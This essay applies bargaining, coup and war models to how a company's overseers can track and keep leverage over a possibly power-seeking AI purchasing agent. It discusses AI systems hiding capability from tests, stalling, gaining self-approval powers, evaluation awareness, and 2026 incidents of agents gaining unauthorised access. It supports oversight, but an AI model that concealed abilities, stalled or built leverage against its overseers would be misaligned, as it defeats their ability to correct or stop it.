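People's payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productively they can use them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1. AI raises s, so people can be as well off as before with a smaller share, which Mohseni writes as x_h. For this payoff formula, x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources three times as productive, people need a third of them to be as well off as before.

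If the two sides fail to agree, the AI takes everything but works without people, and produces θκ. People can also make the failure costly, for example by sabotage, which takes away a further γκ. If the two sides do agree on a share x, the AI produces (1 − x)κ. The agreement is better for the AI only if 1 − x is larger than θ − γ, which means that x must be smaller than 1 − θ + γ. People do better than before AI only if x is larger than x_h. Both conditions can hold only if

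x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The term 1 − θ is what people can withhold, and γ is what they can damage. (The share must also be big enough to keep the labour and infrastructure going.)

Suppose x_h is a third. If the AI is half independent and people could destroy a tenth of its output, the right-hand side is 0.6, and a deal that leaves people better off is possible. If the AI is 80% independent and people could do the same damage, the right-hand side is 0.3, which is just too small. Doubling the damage people could do would raise it to 0.4, which is enough. If the AI is fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce for such a deal to be possible.

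That capacity also shrinks if people do nothing to renew it, because γ is a fraction of the AI's output. Suppose people can destroy 0.4 units. When the AI can produce one unit, γ is 0.4, which is enough to hold even a fully independent AI to a good bargain. If the AI becomes able to produce ten units and people can still destroy only 0.4, γ falls to 0.04.

Capability has no such effect on dependence. If an AI becomes a thousand times more productive but still needs people to keep the power stations running, θ is unchanged and people can withhold the same fraction of its output as before. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring both how capable an AI is and how much of its labour, chips and power still requires people. This seems right for the manufacturer too, especially because a capable system may have reason to hide what it can do.

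The inequality gives only the latest point at which a good bargain is possible, and the actual bargain can turn bad much earlier. Mohseni traces one illustrative path from a dependent AI to an independent one, with x_h at a third and no way for people to damage the AI. The inequality fails 63% of the way along this path, when the AI's independence passes two thirds. But people fall below their old standard of living 27% of the way along, when the AI is only about 34% independent, because its bargaining power (its patience, speed and ability to commit itself) has also been growing. Competition between several AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but never above 1 − θ.

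Mohseni asks whether people do at least as well as they did before AI, which is a different question from whether a shutdown would succeed. A company might be able to stop an agent only at ruinous cost, or it might prosper for years alongside an agent it could not stop. The quantities on the right-hand side are relevant to both questions, and the overseers can try to estimate them.

### Who holds the leverage

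In the model so far, people act as a single party. Suppose instead that the AI needs electricity and can buy it from any of three identical suppliers. If one holds out for better terms, the AI buys from another. In Mohseni's chokepoint result, each supplier then gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the electricity. Only a supplier that nobody can undercut, or a group of suppliers that acts as one, has leverage.

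This changes how the manufacturer should count its safeguards. If any one of four managers can approve the agent's orders, one manager's refusal doesn't stop the agent, because it can get approval from another. Any of the four can block an order only if all of them must approve it. For revoking credentials, however, the company wants several people who can each act alone.

Mohseni also computes an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing. That group stays above its old standard of living until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. The other 95% need an AI that cares about them a great deal when it is only half independent: an alignment of 0.81 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, though the number depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining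 power and more to lose from a conflict. If the majority had the small group's figures for both, it would need no alignment at that stage.

The fact that people still control the chips is therefore not very reassuring to those who don't control them. The manufacturer's directors can rely on the cloud company's off switch only if the cloud company would shut the agent down at their request, even though it also earns money from the agent.

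Mohseni's main assumptions are that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, and that people come to lose more from a conflict while the AI loses less. Each is plausible, but Mohseni does not show that they hold, and none follows from the model. For example, new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and the AI might then never stop depending on people. The illustrative path also has no dates. Overseers can use the model to choose what to measure, but they need other sources to estimate how fast the AI is moving along the path.

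### Dictators and their allies

Political scientists have studied how people lose the ability to stop a ruler who is gaining power. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who governs together with a ruling coalition. The dictator can use the office to take power from these allies, who can deter this only by threatening a coup. Each power grab they leave unpunished strengthens the dictator and makes a later coup less likely to succeed, so the threat becomes less believable. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, and "established" once the ruler is too strong for them to do so.

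This can happen without any dramatic step. Suppose a coup has a 60% chance of success, and the allies would lose as much by failing as they would gain by winning, so they will rebel only if their chances are better than even. The dictator takes over a ministry, which lowers the chance to 55%. A coup seems too violent a response to losing one ministry, so the allies let it pass. The dictator takes another, and the chance falls to 50%. From then on the allies have no reason to rebel over anything, and the dictator can take a third ministry, no larger than the first, without risking a coup.

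The allies should worry more about losing power than about losing money, as McGovern explains in *Dictators Who Dominate* (2016), a dissertation that retells and criticises Svolik's model. If the dictator cheats them of this year's spoils, they can still make sure they get next year's, but they stand to lose the later payments as well once the dictator takes away their means of enforcement. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer's directors should worry more if somebody lets the agent approve its own orders, even if this saves money, than if the agent overspends by a few thousand dollars.

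McGovern objects that Svolik's definition of power, which includes wealth, weapons, followers and charisma, is too broad for anyone to gauge the balance of power in a real regime. A dictator who purges an ally may also destroy that ally's power without gaining any of it. The purge can still help the dictator, who only has to be stronger than any group that could organise against the regime. In McGovern's account, resources count only if the people who hold them can find one another, talk freely and act together. So if the agent runs the company's email and calendars, the team should add a check to the manufacturer's list that the directors, the finance chief and the engineers can reach one another without it.

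Svolik (2012) collected data on leaders and ruling coalitions in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. According to McGovern, about two thirds of the dictators lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that the military took part in almost half of the leadership changes, and that about a third involved open violence. So allies often act against dictators, and many act early. The median dictator lasted 3.5 years, and the mean was 7.2 years, raised by the roughly 10% who lasted at least 20.

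These figures imply that a dictator's risk of losing office falls with time. Half of them were gone after 3.5 years, or about 18% a year. Of the remaining half, four in five were gone by the twentieth year, or about 9% a year. We would expect this if some dictators become established. But the average risk would also fall if no dictator ever grew stronger, because the weak ones would go first and leave the strong ones behind. The data therefore fit Svolik's model but can't confirm it.

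An AI system differs from a dictator in ways that mostly make things harder for the overseers. Allies who depose a dictator have only one person to remove, whereas an AI system may run as thousands of copies, and stopping one achieves little if the rest have the same credentials. Stalin needed years to purge first Trotsky's wing of the party and then Bukharin's, but a single update from its supplier can change what an AI agent is able to do. Stalin's rule ended when he died in 1953, and even an established dictator's allies can hope to outlive him, but an AI system doesn't age. It also may not need to seize power, because people hand tasks over to it.

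In other ways the overseers are better off than a dictator's allies, who have to plot in secret, agree on a successor, and risk execution if they fail. The directors can discuss the agent at an ordinary meeting, as long as it has no access to the discussion, and can go back to last year's software at the risk of losing some money if they turn out to be wrong.

### How fast AI itself is changing

The manufacturer's estimate assumed that the margin would keep shrinking at its recent rate. The best evidence that AI progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing,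 staffing and AI use.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, based on benchmark scores, is quite uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

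Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR also saw no significant bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it was not confident in this finding.

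The estimates rose within weeks as newer data came in. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, reports that a document Anthropic published with its Opus 5.5 model about six weeks before put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The document for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders who can test only released models will tend to see an acceleration late. The post also says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

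Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. In the statement that ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments and customers relying on METR's judgment for one of the numbers they most need.

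METR found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

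The manufacturer can't use METR's figure directly in its own estimate, because benchmark scores on well-specified tasks are only loosely connected to how much a company depends on its agent, which also depends on how much work the managers hand over. But if the agent's supplier is improving its models at anything like Anthropic's pace, each quarterly review now covers about six months of progress at the older rate, and perhaps as much as nine. To see as little change between reviews as they used to, the directors would have to take measurements about every six weeks.

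## Reading evidence that the agent can influence

Over the first three quarters, the manufacturer's suspicion rises from 2% to 4%, then 8%. The odds roughly double each time, so the team must think that each quarter's findings were about twice as likely to come from a dangerous agent as from a harmless one. This factor of about two is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the agent is dangerous divided by its probability if the agent is harmless. As with the monitor's warnings, the team multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

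Suppose server faults leave a two-hour gap in the logs in 20% of quarters, and a dangerous agent would cause one itself in 25% of quarters. The chance of a gap is then 20% with a harmless agent and 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%, with a dangerous one, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If a team initially put the probability that the agent is dangerous at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, a gap raises it to 7.7%, or odds of 1 to 12. A quarter without a gap has a ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, which lowers 4% to about 3%.

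These results depend on the servers as much as on the agent. If faults left a gap in half of all quarters, the ratio would be only 1.25, and the same finding would raise the team's suspicion to 5%. If faults left a gap in one of every hundred quarters, the ratio would be almost 26, and the suspicion would rise to 52%. The directors can therefore get stronger evidence about the agent by buying more reliable servers.

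### Ten reports from one source

Suppose ten managers tell the board that the agent is exceeding its authority, and each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the managers found this out independently, their reports together multiply the odds that the agent is dangerous by about a million, but if they all read the same email from one engineer, the reports multiply the odds by only 4. A second report adds something only if, given the first, it is more likely when the agent is dangerous than when it is harmless, and people forward an alarming email in either case.

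Reports that may or may not share a cause are harder to judge. Suppose ten monitors each independently give a warning with probability 0.8 if the agent is dangerous and 0.2 if it is harmless, but there is also a 10% chance of a fault that sets off all ten at once. A warning from one monitor, considered alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2.9. Warnings from all ten have a ratio of only 2, because the fault causes nearly all such cases when the agent is harmless and about half of them when it is dangerous. Warnings from exactly eight would have a ratio of 4,096, because the fault never sets off just eight.

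Real monitors won't behave this neatly, and nobody should trust a ratio of 4,096. But when all the monitors raise the same alarm at once, overseers should check for a common cause before counting each alarm as separate evidence.

### When a clean record means little

If dangerous agents were careless, a few clean reviews would be strong evidence that an agent is harmless. For example, if a harmless agent has a 90% chance of passing each review and a dangerous one has a 50% chance, ten clean reviews in a row would lower the probability that an agent is dangerous from 20% to about 0.07%.

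If three in four dangerous agents behave well until they have more leverage, those agents will do as well in reviews as a harmless one. The same ten clean reviews would then lower the probability that the agent is dangerous only from 20% to 15.8%. Another hundred would make almost no difference, because the first ten have already ruled out nearly all the dangerous agents that don't wait, and clean reviews can't rule out the ones that do.

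Nobody knows what share of real AI systems are patient, or whether any are. But tests of those systems do have the relevant weakness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

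The problem has probably grown since. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's documentation as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while most alignment scores stayed about the same. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. That seems right if the awareness affects the model's behaviour and not only what it writes.

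A clean result also depends on where people looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The second search is much better evidence that there was no fifth, because it covered more transcripts and finding all four known cases showed that it could detect incidents of this kind.

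### Steps that a well-meaning party would also take

The unapproved vendor and the log gap at least look odd. Often an agent gains leverage through a step that looks like an improvement, such as getting permission to approve its own small orders. Citizens also have trouble telling an improvement from a gain in power when a government reforms the institutions that constrain it.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this with a government and its citizens. The government carries out a reform that may later let it act against the rule of law. After the reform, the citizens must decide whether to replace the government while unsure what it ultimately wants. In the model, their support for the government can lead to democratic backsliding, a gradual move towards authoritarian practices, even if they fundamentally oppose authoritarianism.

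A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Citizens gain 10 by keeping a government they like, but if it is power-seeking and uses the court reform, they also lose 60. They should therefore keep it if the probability that it is power-seeking is below one in six. They initially put that probability at 5%. Every power-seeking government would reorganise the courts, and so would half of the well-meaning ones, because the courts are slow. The reform therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to 9.5%, which is still below one in six, so the citizens keep the government.

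This is an equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The citizens are right to keep a government that is probably harmless, and a power-seeking government has no reason to hold back. Yet in almost one case in ten, the citizens lose the rule of law, which they value six times as much as the government's policies.

The same game has another equilibrium, in which citizens remove any government that tries to reform the courts. If governments care more about staying in office than about the reform, none attempts it. If one did, citizens would think it more likely to be power-seeking, because a power-seeking government has more to gain, and that belief justifies removing it. Citizens are safer in this equilibrium, but the courts stay slow.

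If the manufacturer's directors judge every new permission on its own merits, they can lose control as gradually as a dictator's allies do. They can instead say in advance that no system may approve its own orders. They then give up the convenience of allowing it, but they learn much more if a system later tries.

Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supports the model's implications. Another Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, found that people judged a reform of checks and balances as benign if their own party proposed it and as malicious if the other side did. This held for supporters of both governing and opposition parties. Survey answers are not votes, but the result suggests that people who see the same step may disagree about the likelihood ratio itself. At the manufacturer, the finance chief whose budget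 the agent has rescued and the purchasing manager whose team it replaced are unlikely to read a request for more authority in the same way. (Such loyalties are also one reason why groups disbelieve warnings.)

### Hidden capability

Mohseni shows that when an agent performs below its real ability in a test, this may not be a sign of bad aims, though most people would take it as one.

In the model, the overseers test an AI system and would halt it if they knew it was highly capable. The system gets a value V from continuing to run. It loses something by hiding its ability, and the test detects the concealment with probability η. A capable system benefits from hiding if the loss is less than (1 − η)V. For example, if V is 10 and η is 0.3, it benefits whenever the loss is less than 7.

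That condition does not depend on the system's aims. Mohseni proves that when it holds, all highly capable systems, including aligned ones, hide their capability in every equilibrium where nobody acts at random. Concealment is then equally likely from a well-meaning system and a dangerous one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Mohseni uses "preferences" only to summarise what AI systems reliably do, and makes no claim about their inner states.

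The proof needs two more assumptions. Capability and alignment must be independent, because otherwise learning that a system is capable would also be evidence about its aims. Highly capable systems must also not be too common. If most systems that looked weak were really strong, the overseers would halt the weak-looking ones too, and hiding capability would be pointless.

The result seems less secure for a system trained to be honest. Suppose hiding has a benefit of 7 for any system, but a downside of 8 for a system with this training and 2 for others. Only the others would then hide, so discovering that a system hid something would be strong evidence against it. The overseers would first have to establish that the honesty training had worked, which is hard with tests that a capable system may be able to recognise.

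When overseers discover that an agent has concealed an ability, they learn that it is more capable than they thought and that its other test scores may be too low. This is useful even if the concealment is no evidence about the agent's aims. In the manufacturer's calculation, it might raise the loss from a dangerous agent or lower the chance that a move succeeds, and either change affects the threshold for acting even though the probability of danger stays the same.

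Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable system a reason to look weak. The manufacturer could also base its decision on how long employees can run purchasing by hand. The team can measure this by watching the employees, regardless of how the agent performs in its tests.

### Delays that look innocent at first

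Suppose the directors ask the agent for a complete supplier file, so that people can take over purchasing if necessary. The agent replies that a data migration has to finish first. A month later, the file is still not ready. Software projects often run late, but the agent's leverage grows while the directors wait.

*The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong, 2023) models this problem with two states that bargain over a prize. State 1 is either static or rising, meaning it will grow stronger if the talks drag on. It can stall on purpose, but the talks can stall by accident too, with probability α. State 2 sees the delay but not the cause, and must either attack or wait. A static state is unhappy with the status quo and wants a quick settlement, so only a rising one has a reason to stall.

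With Dong's illustrative values, State 2 gets a payoff of 0.5 from attacking. If a rising State 1 would increase its payoff from war from 0.35 to 0.8, waiting is worth 0.66 to State 2 against a static opponent and 0.30 against a rising one. State 2 should therefore attack once the probability that State 1 is rising exceeds 44%. A rising state always stalls, while talks with a static one stall 45% of the time when α is 0.45. One delay is therefore 2.2 times as likely if State 1 is rising, which would raise State 2's estimate of that probability from 26% to 44%.

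If State 2 starts below 26%, it waits, and a rising opponent gains power in peace. If it starts above 26%, it attacks after any delay, even an accidental one. Between 26% and 44%, these wars happen only because State 2 cannot see what caused the delay. If it could, a rising state would not dare to stall on purpose, and State 2 would tolerate accidental delays.

In a longer version of the model, a rising state needs several periods to complete its rise. It finishes in each period with probability γ, and State 2 would notice if it did. Each further delay without a visible rise multiplies the odds that State 2's opponent is rising by (1 − γ)/α. With γ at 0.1 and α still at 0.45, the odds double with each delay.

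| Delays in a row | State 2's probability that State 1 is rising | Chance that a rising state has already completed its rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 46% | 34% |
| 5 | 63% | 41% |

If State 2 attacks once its suspicion passes 40%, it attacks after the fourth delay. By then, about a third of rising states would already have succeeded. The pattern also depends on accidental delays being fairly rare. If harmless talks stalled 95% of the time, a run of delays would slightly lower State 2's suspicion.

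Dong illustrates the model with two negotiations involving Japan. In August 1903, Japan began talks with Russia over Manchuria. Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holiday plans. Japan tolerated this for months, then decided that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces, and declared war in 1904. In January 1915, Japan presented China with twenty-one demands. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, cited poor health and the need to consult the president. The three-hour meetings, at which he had tea and cigarettes served, went on for weeks while China leaked the worst demands to Britain. Japan did not expect China to gain strength, so it kept talking, and by May foreign opposition had forced it to scale back its demands.

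Both cases fit the model, but Dong chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that states usually behave this way. They do show how much depends on the initial suspicion, since the Chinese excuses were no better than the Russian ones.

Unlike Japan, the manufacturer can estimate α from its own records. If similar files arrived late 45% of the time before the agent took over, one missed date is weak evidence against the agent, but by the fourth the evidence is fairly strong. The directors can also make innocent delays rarer by asking for something small, such as the contact details of ten suppliers by Friday.

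### Two cases from 2026

According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intruding agents in the July incident four days before OpenAI traced them to its own tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be cancelled and learned that they were already void.

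OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July. A presentation on 5 August gave more details. On 26 August, a 37-page technical report from OpenAI and a 91-page independent analysis by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replaced the first account, as Fortune reported that day.

The full account thus arrived at least 41 days after Hugging Face acted. Fortunately, Hugging Face could stop the agents without knowing whose they were. For people trying to judge OpenAI's agents in late July, the many news stories based on OpenAI's first post amounted to a single report from OpenAI itself.

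METR's October review concerned a slower judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses a chain of eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment in its models is limited. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without people noticing. The report lists among its limitations that this claim may be wrong. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

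Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

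That doubt about the methods limits how much the verdict should reassure anyone. Suppose a process like this one would conclude "low" 90% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it is not. A verdict of "low" would then reduce a 20% suspicion that the risk is not low only to about 14%. Agreement based on the models' limited capabilities also goes out of date as the models improve. If Mohseni is right, a strong system may also have reason to hide its capabilities, although Jurkovic and colleagues' doubts don't show that any of Anthropic's models did so.

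### Writing down predictions first

In hindsight, almost any finding can fit either hypothesis. An agent that passes a test may be safe or may have recognised the test, and one that fails may be dangerous or just clumsy. Before each review, the manufacturer's team should therefore write down how likely each finding would be from a harmless agent and from one that is seeking leverage. Their list might look like this.

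| Finding at the next review | If harmless | If seeking leverage | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes every scheduled test | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Every odd order comes with a sensible explanation | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| The supplier file arrives complete and on time | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| A spot check finds an order beyond the agent's authority | 5% | 20% | 4 |

The first two findings are reassuring but should not change anyone's mind. A capable agent can write a sensible explanation whatever its aims, so the explanation attached to the unapproved order in the first quarter was very weak evidence that its aims were good.

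The supplier file is better evidence because an agent seeking leverage would have to give some up to fake it. Such an agent loses leverage when people become able to do its work, whereas a harmless agent loses nothing. Restrictions can make signals more reliable in the same way, if they set back a dangerous agent more than a harmless one.

A high cost alone does not make an action good evidence of sincerity. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes the full text of a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's intentions by listing safety measures that hurt it commercially. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June. thezvi accepts that such steps came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. To the extent that the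 same pressures would have forced a less sincere company to act the same way, the steps are weak evidence of sincerity.

The percentages in the team's list are guesses, and the finance chief and the purchasing manager will probably dispute them. It is better for them to do so before the review. If the supplier file then fails to arrive, they will already have agreed that this is three times as likely if the agent is seeking leverage, and it will be harder for either of them to dismiss the late file as meaningless.

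## Choosing between acting now, bargaining and waiting

Suppose the supplier file is late for the fourth time and the directors now take the danger seriously. They could cancel the agent, wait for another review, or look for terms that suit both sides, such as leaving the agent in charge of purchasing if it gives up the payment system. In Mohseni's model, bargaining requires only that each side's actions affect the other, so nobody has to negotiate with the software in words.

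Political scientists have found that bargaining can fail even when both sides know all the facts and would prefer a deal.

### Why two sides that want a deal may not get one

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen. War destroys things, so there should always be some division that both rivals prefer to fighting. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) illustrates this with an example in which two sides compete for a pot of resources. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4.

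The two sides may miss such a split because they disagree about the odds. If one side puts its chance of winning at 80% and the other puts its own at 60%, they will hold out for at least 0.64 and 0.48, which add up to more than the whole pot. Goldstein expects this to be a particular problem with AI, because its capabilities are hard to measure and some people will assume they cannot lose.

Better information would solve that, but not the *commitment problem*. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because the weaker party will be unable to enforce them later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces three kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power: preventive wars, preemptive attacks, and fights over things that will determine who is stronger later.

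### The two-stage condition

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) uses a model with only two stages. In each stage, a rising side and a declining side have a pie worth 1 to divide. The rising side offers a share, and the declining side accepts it or fights. If they fight, each side loses C, and the winner takes both pies, regardless of any earlier division. (C here is the loss from fighting, not the loss from a false alarm.) The declining side wins a fight with probability P in the first stage and with a probability below one half in the second.

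If the declining side fights immediately, it expects 2P − C. If it accepts, the most it can get in the first stage is the whole pie, worth 1. By the second stage, fighting would bring it less than 1 in total, so it will not risk what it already has, and the rising side can safely offer it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining side, and it fights early if

2P − C > 1.

With P at 0.8 and C at 0.5, fighting is worth 1.1 to the declining side, so it goes to war. The rising side expects 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 from the war. If the rising side could bind itself to give up the whole first pie and a tenth of the second, the declining side would do just as well without the risk, and the rising side would keep 0.9. Because nobody can enforce that promise, the rising side ends up worse off by the equivalent of a whole pie.

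If the manufacturer's directors faced this game in the second quarter, when a move succeeds 95% of the time, fighting would be better than any available deal as long as C was below 0.9. In the fourth quarter, when a move succeeds 60% of the time, C would have to be below 0.2. Once P falls to 0.5, fighting can't meet this condition, however small C is. So the directors have the most reason to reject a bargain when the agent looks least threatening. But the model assumes that the two sides want opposite things, and the directors don't know whether they and their agent do.

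### What people do in the laboratory

Abbink and colleagues tested the model with 230 students in Nanjing, who played three versions of the game for 20 rounds each. Each pie was 10 tokens, and the declining side's chance of winning fell to 30% in the second stage. In the baseline, fighting early was worth an average of 11 tokens to the declining side, more than the rising side could offer in the first stage. In the second version it was worth only 9, so an offer of 9 should have been enough to prevent a fight. In the third, a computer enforced whatever the rising side promised for the second stage. Another 240 students played four further versions.

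| Version | Early chance of winning | Cost of fighting | Prediction | Share who fought early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 5 | Always fight | 56.6% |
| Lower early chance | 70% | 5 | Never fight | 41.0% |
| Binding promise | 80% | 5 | Never fight | 44.3% |
| Players could chat first | 80% | 5 | Always fight | 28.9% |
| Same partner every round | 80% | 5 | Always fight | 37.4% |
| High cost | 80% | 9 | Never fight | 26.8% |
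| Low cost | 80% | 1 | Always fight | 71.8% |

The first three results differ in the direction the model predicts, but by much less than it predicts. People sometimes kept the peace when they should have fought, and sometimes fought when they should have accepted. Some of these mistakes were minor. A baseline player who took a sure 10 tokens over a gamble worth 11 may have disliked risk. It is harder to excuse players in the second version, who fought 25.1% of the time when offered all 10 tokens, giving up a sure 10 for a gamble worth 9.

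The rising players behaved much as the commitment problem implies. In the baseline, they offered the entire first pie in 54.3% of cases. When the game went on, they offered on average less than half a token of the second pie. They could also announce their second offer in advance, but the announcement was not binding and had no detectable effect on whether the other side fought.

Binding promises helped less than they should have, partly because many players promised too little. The two offers totaled less than 11 tokens in 42.2% of cases, and the other side then fought 59.8% of the time, compared with 31.8% when the offers totaled 11 or more. The benefit went to the declining side, which earned 11.8 tokens per round instead of 10.2, while the rising side's earnings hardly changed.

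Letting the students chat roughly halved the number of wars. Many pairs settled on an equal split, and the declining side earned no less than it did without chat. This is encouraging for diplomacy, but overseers should be careful about applying it to AI. The students were talking to other students, who probably shared their idea of fairness. An AI agent might not share that idea but still be just as good at talking people out of acting. The stakes were also tiny, since a whole pie was worth two yuan.

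### Many small steps

In the experiment, power shifted in one large step, whereas the manufacturer's agent gains influence gradually. Goldstein cites an argument by Fearon that rational parties may still be able to avoid conflict by bargaining when power shifts continuously, which would make sudden jumps the main danger. But Krainin (2017) showed that many small shifts can together cause war, and that the war may begin well after the shift has started.

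In an example with invented numbers, two sides divide one pie a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all the pies that are left. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning, which falls by four percentage points a year. If it fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − C = 7 − C pies, where C is its loss from fighting. If it waits, it gets at most 1 pie this year, and fighting next year would be worth 0.66 × 9 − C = 5.94 − C. Waiting is therefore worth at most 6.94 − C, so it fights now. The four-point drop is enough to cause a war because it lowers the declining side's chance of winning all nine remaining pies. If only two pies were at stake, the same drop would not cause a war.

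Now suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls by two points a year for three years, then by seven. The rising side can keep the declining side satisfied for the first three years, and war breaks out in the fourth. Neither side would gain by starting it sooner. The manufacturer's chance of success also falls slowly at first and then faster, so the directors can learn little from a peaceful first year with the agent about whether a later conflict is avoidable.

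One of Goldstein's proposals is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. In the ten-year example, a cap that held the drop to three points a year would prevent the war, because waiting would then be worth up to 7.03 − C. People would only have to slow the agent's growth, although real overseers would have trouble working out by how much.

### What makes acting first attractive

The condition 2P − C > 1 leaves out much of what leaders consider. Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the motive for a preventive war depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' attitude to risk and their political security at home also matter.

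Levy also notes that a very large advantage can weaken the motive to act, because a rival that is still tiny poses no immediate threat. This fits the manufacturer's first quarter, when acting would almost certainly work but nobody sees a reason to do it.

The likelihood of a later war is the easiest factor to get wrong. In 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, said, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." Someone certain that a war will come has ruled out the best reason for waiting, which is that it may never happen. The manufacturer's directors would make the same mistake if they treated a steep rise in the agent's leverage as proof that the agent will eventually use that leverage against them.

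A declining state can also look for allies or rebuild its own strength. Levy suspects great powers distrust alliances as a long-term solution, but thinks rebuilding may be the better choice when the threat is not yet immediate. For the manufacturer, rebuilding would mean hiring and training buyers. Unlike cancelling the agent, this is useful even if the agent is harmless.

Powell adds a reason for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival year after year can cost more than trying to remove the threat once. If monitoring the agent costs the manufacturer 3 a quarter and replacing it costs 20, the total spent on monitoring exceeds the cost of replacement in the seventh quarter. The directors might then reasonably replace an agent that isn't getting stronger, unless its services are worth the cost of monitoring it.

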